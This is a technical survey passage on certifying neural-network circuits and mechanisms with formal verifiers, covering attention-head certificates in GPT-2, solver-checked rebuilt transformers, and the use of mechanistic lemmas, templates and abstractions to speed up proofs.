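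As the region shrinks to a single point, the replacement values become the original ones, and even an empty circuit passes. The MNIST results follow this trend, with the proved circuits shrinking from 17.0 to 11.3 neurons when the radius falls from 0.01 to 0.005. A small circuit can therefore pass because the components outside it still carry most of the information about the image. Ordinary patching is meant to remove that information by using values from different inputs. Removing it here would require a region that includes quite different images, and regions that wide are hard for current verifiers to handle.

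### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The components are

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ xor x₂
v₆ = 0

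The equal pairs cancel, so the network's output is x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the match | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

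Removing any one component from the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves a circuit that works. A search that only removes one component at a time can therefore stop at all three components and miss the smaller circuit.

This can't happen if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. In that case, one greedy pass produces a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their test has this property under three conditions: the test covers varying inputs and varying replacement values together, the region for replacement values contains the region for inputs, and the network can reach every mixture of activations in which some components take their values from one input and the rest from another.

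The last condition is very strong. In the example network, A = 0.2 occurs only at x = 0.2 and B = 0.3 only at x = 0.8, so no single input produces both. Neurons in trained networks also share inputs, so they will usually violate the condition too. When the condition fails, the theorem does not guarantee that the circuit is minimal, but the proof that the circuit matches the network remains valid.

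The verifier gets 45 seconds of case splitting per query, and if it can't prove in that time that a component can be removed, the component stays. A final circuit may therefore contain components that are unnecessary but hard to prove unnecessary.

To find out how far a circuit is from the smallest possible size, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every matching circuit must include at least one. If {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets, every matching circuit must contain a and either b or c (or both), so it has at least two components. For each of 50 MNIST images, they tested removing up to three neurons at a time, which can take up to 6,579 queries per image. Some of the greedy circuits were as small as the resulting lower limit, so they are the smallest possible, provided that adding components never breaks a match.

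### Certifying where an attention head looks

Circuit claims about language models often concern attention, such as "this head attends to the earlier copy of a repeated name". In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the team that developed CROWN) try to certify such claims over a region of embeddings. They let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε and ask whether the same token still receives the most attention. They also ask about the total share of attention that chosen tokens receive, and about the entropy of the attention, which measures how widely it is spread.

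Attention scores multiply queries by keys, and linear bounds lose precision on such products. Zhang and colleagues instead use polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by writing each uncertain quantity as a polynomial in variables that range from −1 to 1. Adding or multiplying two polynomials gives another polynomial, so these steps lose no precision. In the earlier example of a query x and a key −x, the best mix of linear planes gave an upper bound of 1 on the product. The polynomial for the product is −x², which is never positive, so this method gives the exact upper bound, 0.

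To certify the top token, the program subtracts its score from a rival's and bounds the resulting polynomial. Suppose the difference is

−3 + α₁ − 2α₁² + α₁α₂

The terms α₁ and α₁α₂ are each at most 1, and −2α₁² is at most 0. The total is therefore at most −1, so the rival can never score higher. A method that ignored the square and let α₁² range from −1 to 1 would get an upper bound of +1 and fail. Softmax keeps scores in the same order, so the program can skip it for this query.

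For the other two queries, the program uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. For example, if there are only two tokens, with weights of 45% to 60% and 40% to 48%, the bounds taken separately allow the second weight to be larger than the first. But if the second is 48%, the first must be 52%.

### Two heads with the same label

The main example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the model's first layer, as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 prompts that each contain a repeated name and tried to certify both heads.

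| Head | Attends as labelled on the original prompts | Certified at ε = 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |

They describe this gap as invisible to single-input inspection, but the original prompts already distinguish the heads, since head 0.1 fails to attend as labelled on 24 of them. The certificates also show that head 0.1's attention is easy to disturb on prompts where it does attend as labelled.

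A failed certification can mean that the attention changes or that the bound is too loose. For this query in GPT-2's first layer, looseness is probably a minor factor. In a separate test of all 12 heads at a radius of 0.001, the program certified 70.2% of the queries and an attack changed the top token in 27.3%, leaving 2.5% undecided.

It is less clear what stability shows about a head's role. The program jointly certified heads 0.3 and 0.4, which don't have the duplicate-token label, on all 60 prompts at a radius of 0.001. It certified the labelled pair on only one prompt, even at half that radius. A head that always attended to the first token would be perfectly stable but would pass no information about repeated names to the rest of the network.

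The certificate establishes how the attention behaves, but a researcher has to decide from the task whether that behaviour is useful. In the paper's pruning experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with two layers, two heads per layer and 1,218 parameters to find a marked token, then removed a head. Their rule removes the head with the more stable attention, because the task needs attention that moves with the token. In the GPT-2 example, stability counts in a head's favour. Over 20 training runs, models pruned by their rule averaged 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% for a rule based on gradients. The two rules chose different heads in only eight runs.

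### Estimated errors in deeper layers

The two-head comparison uses the first layer, where the program can bound every source of error with a formula. Later layers are harder because the program needs the set of values that the earlier layers can produce. Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear function that has the same slopes as the network at the original input, then add a remainder to cover the network's curvature.

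A valid remainder has to allow for the largest change in slope anywhere in the region. The program instead measures the slopes at 30 sampled points, takes the largest change it finds, adds a correction for what may happen between the points, and applies a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Sampling can miss the largest change. For example, ReLU(x − 0.9) is flat at x = 0, and over the range from −1 to 1 its slope differs only in the top 5%. Thirty uniformly random points all miss that part about 21% of the time. The largest change found is then zero, and multiplying it by the safety factor still gives zero. The program places half its points near corners of the region, which would catch this case, but a GPT-2 prompt of eight tokens has 6,144 dimensions and far too many corners to sample.

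The paper also derives a rigorous remainder. In tests on a small four-layer model, the sampled remainder, including its safety factor, was at most 1.33% of the rigorous one. Zhang and colleagues treat this as support for soundness, but an estimate below a valid upper bound can also be below the true error. If the true error is 5 and the rigorous bound is 100, an estimate of 1 is too low. The comparison mainly shows that a fully rigorous version would need a remainder at least 75 times larger, which could leave few certificates.

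The estimate failed with a safety factor of 1.5, when an attack overturned two certificates about GPT-2's next token. The researchers raised the factor to 2, and attacks then contradicted none of their 450 checks on the outputs of GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model. They chose the new factor after seeing the failures, so this result is weak evidence that the estimate will hold on new prompts.

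| Model and claim | Radius | Certified | Survived attack | Uses a sampled remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, top token in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | No |
| GPT-2 small, top token in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | Yes |
| GPT-2 small, top token in third layer | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| GPT-2 medium, top token in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | Yes |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | Yes |

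The gap between the certified share and the share that survived attack widens after the first layer, mainly because the program keeps only 128 of the thousands of slope directions and covers the rest with the remainder. Computing time also rises, from about 5 seconds per prompt in the first layer of GPT-2 small to about 45 minutes in the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters.

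Some of the paper's other figures look inconsistent with soundness. No attack can break a valid certificate, so the certified share can never exceed the share that survives attack. But in the last layer of the small four-layer model, the program certified 85% of the top-token queries at one radius, and only 80% survived. The largest discrepancy is in GPT-2's first layer, for claims about the share of attention on chosen tokens, where the program certified 85.4% at a radius of 0.005 and only 44.8% survived. Zhang and colleagues present a smaller gap of this kind as an advantage of their method and explain that the attack disrupts attention in queries their method certifies. Such disruptions would be counterexamples to the certificates, so either some certificates are false or the two percentages measure different things. The comparison of heads 0.1 and 0.10 depends on top-token claims, for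 which the certified share in GPT-2's first layer stayed below the surviving share at every radius they tested.

### Regions that contain only one sentence

Even a sound certificate may cover very few inputs that could occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny. In the closest pair, the largest difference in any coordinate is 0.030. The radii they use for that model, 0.001 and 0.002, are 3% to 7% of this distance, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence.

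They report no such measurement for GPT-2, whose embeddings may be on a different scale. But the radius of 0.0005 that separates the two heads is even smaller, so those regions may also contain no second sentence. If so, the certificates would apply to attacks that alter embeddings directly, or serve as a stress test of the head. They wouldn't show that a head behaves the same way on other sentences, which the 60 different prompts test more directly.

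The method also accepts regions of other shapes. In one experiment on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues took sets of five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and, for each set, built a region containing all five and the mixtures between them. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ones. Over the small regions, both first-layer heads passed every query. Over the regions built from three sets of paraphrases, the program certified the top token in 43% to 57% of queries for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. Most points in these regions still don't correspond to any text, but the certificates cover several sentences that a person might write.

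### Rebuilding a model so that a solver can check it

Another way to get a wider claim is to change the network. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checks circuits with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The main result is about quote closing, where the model must choose a single or double quotation mark to match an earlier one.

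The starting point is a model of about the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads. Somani made several changes to remove operations that are hard for a solver:

1. Sparsemax replaces softmax. It also produces weights that add up to 1, but it is piecewise linear. For two scores that differ by 0.6 it gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and for a difference of 1 or more it gives 1 and 0.
2. LeakyReLU, which consists of two straight lines, replaces the smooth activation function in the MLPs.
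3. Further training makes it possible to remove all 25 layer normalisations.
4. Short symbolic programs replace the attention heads in the circuit. They choose where to attend from the tokens and their positions, so the circuit no longer multiplies queries by keys.

Removing the normalisations raised the model's loss on web text by only 0.0087. Before the programs were installed, the model's loss was 3.206, compared with 3.134 for the ordinary GPT-2-style model trained for the study.

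The final circuit has three edges, or connections between components. Information passes from the embeddings to the first MLP, then to a program head, and from there to the logits. Somani verified four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds:

- The circuit always chooses the same quotation mark as a reference program.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the prompt don't affect the choice.
- Setting any one edge to zero changes the answer on at least some prompts.
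- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final internal list from which the model computes its logits.

These properties concern only the choice between the two quotation marks, so the proof would still be correct if the full model gave some other token a higher logit than either.

They also describe the rebuilt model, which may not work as the original did. For example, in an experiment with a model of about 8,000 parameters, Somani installed a program as an attention head and retrained the model to repair the damage. The model performed the task again, but it had learned to bypass the program. When the training penalised this, a later head did the work instead. The programs stayed essential only under a stricter procedure that also replaced that head.

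For the larger model, Somani therefore froze every parameter except those that carry the program head's output. Removing that head also removes all the effects of the new training, so the training can't have created a bypass, but one that existed earlier could remain.

A related task, choosing a square or curly closing bracket, suggests why rebuilding was necessary. It needs the same kind of algorithm as choosing a quotation mark. When Somani tried to extract a bracket circuit from the larger model instead of building one, small circuits were nearly always right but failed on some new prompts. The only exact circuit kept all 144 heads. Somani concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".

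### What a solver adds when the inputs can be listed

A computer can run the circuit on all 1,280 prompts to determine whether it always agrees with the reference program and whether irrelevant changes affect its answers. To show that an edge is necessary, it can delete the edge, rerun the prompts and find one changed answer. Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to establish agreement for the small models, which have 128 inputs per task, and that this part of the proof mainly checks that the circuit was extracted and encoded correctly.

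Robustness to internal changes is different, because it covers infinitely many possibilities. But once the last normalisation is gone, the logits depend linearly on the final list of numbers, and a short formula gives the exact answer. If the right quotation mark leads by m, and w lists the differences between the two marks' output weights, then

largest safe change = m / Σ|wᵢ|

If the lead is 3 and the weight differences add up to 200, no change smaller than 0.015 in each number can alter the choice. The smallest such limit over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

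For the large model, the verification program works through one prompt at a time, calculates the logits as exact fractions and compares them, so the solver doesn't have to search. Using exact fractions avoids the rounding errors that can undermine other verifiers' results, but the proof applies to the exact version of the circuit, not to the rounded arithmetic of the software that normally runs it. The program also provides a second implementation of the circuit to check against that software.

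The solver would be more useful for a domain too large to list, such as all prompts up to a certain length. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts, which shows that the circuit doesn't close quotes correctly in general and that a solver can find errors that a fixed list of test prompts misses.

### Networks that convert into programs

Transformer programs, introduced by Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), are transformers constrained during training so that their weights convert automatically into a readable computer program. The program is the network's complete algorithm, and its discrete steps are much easier for a solver to handle than ordinary attention.

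A readable program can still be incorrect. A program meant to count how often each token occurs in a sequence (a histogram) could score 100% on a test set and still miscount a sequence outside it. A solver could search for such a counterexample among all sequences up to a stated length.

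## Using knowledge of a mechanism to help a verifier

Once someone has proved a claim about part of a network, a verifier can use it as a step in a larger proof. Knowledge of how the network works can enter in four places:

- a lemma about a group of neurons, such as a limit on their combined output
- an intermediate property, which describes the values at a hidden layer and so divides the proof in two
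- a choice of where to split the query into cases
- a smaller abstract network whose behaviour contains the original's, so that a property proved for the small network also holds for the large one

The knowledge can come from a person who has studied the network, or a program can mine it from the network's weights and activations.

### One lemma in place of many cases

Take n copies of the pair of neurons from the earlier example, give each copy its own input between −1 and 1, and add up the outputs:

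S = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5)]

Each pair's output is at most 0.5, so S is at most 0.5n. Optimised linear bounds give 0.75 for each pair and 0.75n in total, so a verifier using them would have to split to prove that S ≤ 0.6n.

Splitting one copy doesn't change the bounds for the others. A pair's bound starts at 0.75, and it can't fall below 0 in any case that contains inputs, because the pair's output is never negative. Splitting a copy therefore lowers the total by at most 0.75. The total has to fall by 0.15n, so the verifier must split at least 0.2n copies before it can close a case that contains inputs. The first split on a copy always leaves some inputs on each side, so the tree has at least 2^(0.2n) final cases, which is 1,024 for n = 50.

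The actual number is much larger. When x is negative, both neurons are zero and the pair's bound falls by 0.75, but it falls by only 0.25 when x is positive. If the verifier always splits on the sign of x, 50 copies produce 125,491 final cases and 100 copies produce about 12 billion. The first search would take a little over two minutes and the second about five months at β-CROWN's average speed on the CIFAR-10 queries described earlier.

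A person who reads the weights can see that each pair clamps its input to the range from 0 to 0.5. Proving that S ≤ 0.5n therefore takes only n checks, one per pair, and the bound holds for all real inputs, not just those between −1 and 1.

The example is unusually favourable because the copies share no inputs. A program that detected this could find each pair's maximum separately, with two cases per pair, or 100 cases for 50 copies. Neurons in trained networks usually share inputs, which rules out this shortcut. The clamp lemma would still apply, because it holds for any inputs, however they depend on one another.

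### Finding the group automatically

A verifier can sometimes find such a lemma without a person's help. Multi-neuron relaxation, which relaxes several neurons jointly, can produce A − B ≤ 0.5 for A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 0.5). This is the upper bound in the clamp lemma.

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) computes such relaxations by approximating the smallest convex region around several neurons' joint values. It proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

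The program also needs a way to select which neurons to group. Fifty copies of the pair contain 100 neurons, which form 4,950 possible pairs, but only 50 of those share an input. Someone who knows which neurons work together can select those 50 directly.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choose the groups with a rule adapted from those used to select splits. In each round, their program picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer and adds inequalities that involve at least two of them. To find the constant in each inequality, it computes a bound for every combination of the chosen neurons' signs and keeps the weakest, so that the inequality is valid for all the combinations.

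With the usual upper lines for A and B, one inequality of this form is

A − B ≤ 0.25x + 0.375

An ordinary linear bound on the same pair is A − B ≤ 1 − 0.5x. The first bound rises with x and the second falls. They meet at x = 0.83, so together they limit the pair's output to 0.583. This is just within the required limit of 0.6 and can be shown without recognising the clamp.

However, Shmuel and Katz allow at most ten rounds, so their program would tighten at most ten of the 50 pairs. Even with a perfect bound of 0.5 for each of those ten, the total would fall only from 37.5 to 35, and the property requires 30. If the verifier kept the ten inequalities during the search, it would still need 2,745 final cases. This is far fewer than 125,491, but the number would again grow exponentially with more copies.

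The method was tested in Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex, on 344 robustness queries about small networks that recognize handwritten digits. It ran only once per query, before the first split, and each query had a time limit of 235 minutes.

| Relaxation before the first split | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron separately | 202 | 751 seconds |
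| A few selected groups | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Nearly all groups of neighbouring neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

The selected groups helped most on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. Relaxing nearly all the groups usually took too long. But on a network that includes multiplication and softmax, it solved all 36 queries, while relaxing only the selected groups solved 29 and relaxing neurons separately solved 10. A better way of choosing groups could therefore still bring large gains, and knowledge of the mechanism might supply one.

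### Dividing a proof at a hidden layer

To prove that every input in a region A leads to an output with property B, a verifier can look for an intermediate property M of the values at some hidden layer. It then proves two statements:

1. Every input in A produces hidden values that satisfy M.
2. All hidden values that satisfy M lead to an output with property B.

A proof can be split at a hidden layer using a condition M on that layer's values. The first half proves that every allowed input produces values satisfying M, and the second proves that all values satisfying M lead to an acceptable output. Each half involves fewer neurons. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, splitting the proof after the fifth layer reduces the worst case from 2³⁰⁰ cases to 2²⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰. Finding M is difficult because the first statement is false if M permits too few hidden values, and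 the second is false if it permits too many.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, mined these properties from data. They ran 384,221 inputs through one ACAS Xu network and recorded which neurons were on (positive) and which were off (zero). Then they trained decision trees to predict the network's advisory from the on/off states in one layer. A path through a tree gives a pattern, such as "neuron 3 on, neuron 17 off", and every recorded input that matched the pattern led to the same advisory. Finally, they used the verifier Reluplex to try to prove that the pattern always leads to that advisory.

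One pattern in the fifth layer predicted "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 of the inputs. The researchers used it on three properties that each require this advisory throughout a region where the intruder is far away.

| Property | Direct proof with Reluplex | Proof using the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | No result after 12 hours | Longest parallel job took 2 hours 10 minutes |
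| 3 | About 5 hours | Longest parallel job took 1 hour 30 minutes |

Only property 1 followed the two-step scheme. Reluplex took 2 minutes for the first statement and 5 for the second. For properties 2 and 3, no single pattern covered the whole region. The best matched 5,276 of the 7,618 recorded inputs in property 2's region. The researchers therefore used the recorded sign patterns to divide the region into many parts and checked the parts in parallel. The times in the table are for the longest job, so the total computation was greater, and comparing these times with a single direct run overstates the method's advantage.

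The pattern also became much harder to read. To make the second statement provable for property 1, the researchers had to fix the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Fixing these states helps the verifier because it makes most of the layer linear, but the list gives a person little idea of why the aircraft should hold its course. Other patterns in the study were easier to interpret. The researchers converted some of them into ranges for the five inputs, and experts on the collision-avoidance system confirmed that the resulting rules were valid.

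### Reusing an intermediate property

A verifier can prove an intermediate property once and reuse it for many queries. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) calls such a property a template. Each template is a set of ranges for the neurons in a hidden layer, and the verifier proves that all values within those ranges lead to the right answer. For each new query, it propagates bounds only as far as that layer. If the resulting ranges lie inside the template, the proof is finished.

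Even when two input regions barely overlap, the ranges one produces in later layers can fit inside the other's. Fischer and colleagues compared two kinds of change to images of digits. One let every pixel change by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other let the four pixels in a small square take any values. The second region doesn't fit inside the first, but in a network trained to be robust, its ranges fitted inside the first region's in 61% of tests after one layer and 83% after five. In later experiments, up to 95% of queries matched a template.

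A match saves only the remaining layers, so the possible gain is limited. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, estimate it as

speed-up = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L)

where L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer, ρ is the share of queries that match, and c is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of the ordinary verification time. With seven layers, a template at layer 3, an 80% match rate and c = 0.1, verification is about 1.6 times as fast. If no query matches, it takes 10% longer than without templates.

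Das and colleagues tested a fixed policy from earlier work, with one template at each of layers 2 and 3, on queries that let an attacker change a limited number of pixels. The policy made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks and slowed it by up to 14% on others. Networks trained to be provably robust generally had more matches, while no query matched for a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way.

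They attribute the difference to which neurons are unstable in each query. A template that covers many queries has to allow for every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If these neurons differ widely between queries, the template includes so many that the verifier can't prove it. Their program, FastCert, therefore tries 200 sample queries per image before deciding whether to use templates and where to place them. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy.

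These experiments used verifiers that propagate bounds without splitting. The savings are a modest constant factor, whereas in the n-pair example a single lemma removes the need for an exponential search.

### Knowing where to split

In the n-pair example, the order of the splits greatly affects the size of the search. Splitting a pair on B first leaves its bound at 0.75, so a verifier that always began with B would need about 28 billion non-empty final cases for 50 copies, compared with 125,491 if it split only on A. Someone who understood the pair could tell the verifier to split on A. The search would still be exponential, because the verifier would still have to split pairs.

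The branching rule from Li and colleagues, described earlier, uses each failed bound to decide how to branch. On one deep CIFAR-10 network, it cut the average number of cases per query from 1,699 to 8. On a wider network, it raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884 because a few queries became much harder, although the median fell from 5 to 4.

One of their tests suggests that to guide the splits, a researcher has to know where the relaxation is loose as well as which neurons matter to the real network. The rule normally weights each neuron's error by that neuron's coefficient in the relaxed network. When the researchers used the real network's gradients instead, the average number of cases on the deep network rose from 8 to more than 310,000. A neuron that is central to a circuit may be stable throughout the region, in which case splitting on it would achieve nothing.

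Human insight can also concern the property instead of the network. Fukuda and colleagues designed SABRE to split on the difference between two runs because the property limits that difference. The program automatically chooses which neuron's difference to use. Of the ACAS Xu queries that bounds alone could not settle, SABRE settled 67, while two versions of ordinary neuron splitting settled 9 and 12. Choosing the differences at random still settled 44, so most of the improvement came from the researchers' decision to split on differences.

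That choice doesn't suit every query. On CIFAR-10, when the two inputs could differ by only 1/256 of the pixel range, SABRE settled 5 extra queries and each version of ordinary splitting settled 16. At 3/256, SABRE settled 8 and the others settled 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's weaker result at 1/256 to the small differences between the runs, which leave little for a split on the difference to remove, and to the CIFAR-10 network's many unstable neurons.

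### Replacing the network with a smaller one

A verifier can also work on a simplified network, provided that the simplification never hides a violation. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(2a + b) and ReLU(a + 2b) from inputs a and b between 0 and 1, and the output is their sum. A program can merge them into one neuron and count it twice:

2 × ReLU(2a + 2b)

Since a and b are never negative, the small network's output is always at least as large as the original's. Its maximum is 8, so a proof that it is at most 10 also holds for the original. If the property is that the output is at most 7, the small network has a counterexample at a = b = 1. The original gives 6 there, so the counterexample doesn't apply to it, and the program has to undo the merge. This cycle of simplifying, checking and restoring detail is called abstraction and refinement.

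*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applied the idea to ACAS Xu, with Marabou as the underlying verifier. On the queries that both versions solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with abstraction and 63,671 seconds without it. This roughly 60-fold improvement is relative to the Marabou of that time, and verifiers have since become much faster on these networks. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), by Liu, Xing and colleagues (a different team from the one that worked on transformers), used another way of merging and refining. It reported speeds 11.6 to 26.6 times those of the closest earlier approach, and cut Marabou's verification time by up to 86.3%.

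In both systems, a program chooses which neurons to merge without any account of what they do. A person who understood the n-pair network could make a far simpler replacement by substituting a number between 0 and 0.5 for each pair, which would leave no ReLUs for the verifier to split. Wu and colleagues similarly used an explanation of their group-operation models to design simpler, idealised networks. But these networks don't contain the original models' behaviour by construction, so the researchers had to bound the difference separately.

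### Proving the lemma for the real weights

Knowledge used only to choose splits can't make a proof unsound, because the two cases of a split always cover the whole query. A mistaken belief can only slow the verifier down. In the other three places, the verifier relies on the claim being true, so someone has to prove it.

Fischer and colleagues state as a theorem that any proof using a template is valid if a sound verifier handles the first layers and all values inside the template lead to the right answer. It doesn't matter how the template was found, so it can come from a guess, a decision tree or a reverse-engineered circuit.

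Shmuel and Katz use a slightly weaker condition for lemmas. A lemma has to hold only for counterexamples, which are inputs in the region that violate the property. If the property is that a single pair's output is at most 0.4, any counterexample must have x above 0.4. So "x > 0.4" is a valid lemma for this query, although it is false for most of the region. If the lemmas contradict one another, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

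The proof must use the network's actual weights, because a description can be nearly right and still lead to a false theorem. Suppose training produced this pair instead of an exact clamp:

ReLU(x) − 0.98 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

For inputs between −1 and 1, the pair's output never exceeds 0.51. A researcher might reasonably say that the pair clamps its input to at most 0.5, and patching tests would probably support this. But if the query allows x up to 10, the output reaches 0.69. With n such pairs, the total S can reach 0.69n, so the property S ≤ 0.6n is false. A verifier that assumed the researcher's lemma without checking it would report the property as proved, but checking the lemma first would reveal the counterexample at x = 10.

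The proof also has to bound whatever the lemma leaves out. With 50 exact pairs, the lemma limits the total to 25 and the property allows 30, so the rest of the network can add at most 5. If there are 100 unexplained neurons and each can add up to 0.04, their combined bound is 4 and the proof succeeds. With 200 such neurons the bound is 8 and the proof fails, even if their real effects mostly cancel. Compact proofs have the same problem with their remainders. The verifier may be able to help, because it can bound the unexplained neurons with linear functions that keep their signs, and split on them if necessary.

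In the experiments on groups, patterns, templates and merged networks, people specified what kind of fact to look for, such as an on/off pattern in one layer, and programs found the particular facts used in each proof. None of these experiments started from a researcher's account of the algorithm a network had learned.

For the largest-of-four transformers, a verifier could use the theorem behind the cubic proof as a lemma, but the theorem leaves so few combinations that an ordinary program can check them one by one. A verifier would be more useful for a network that people understand only in part. Lemmas would cover the known mechanism, and the verifier would have to search the rest.
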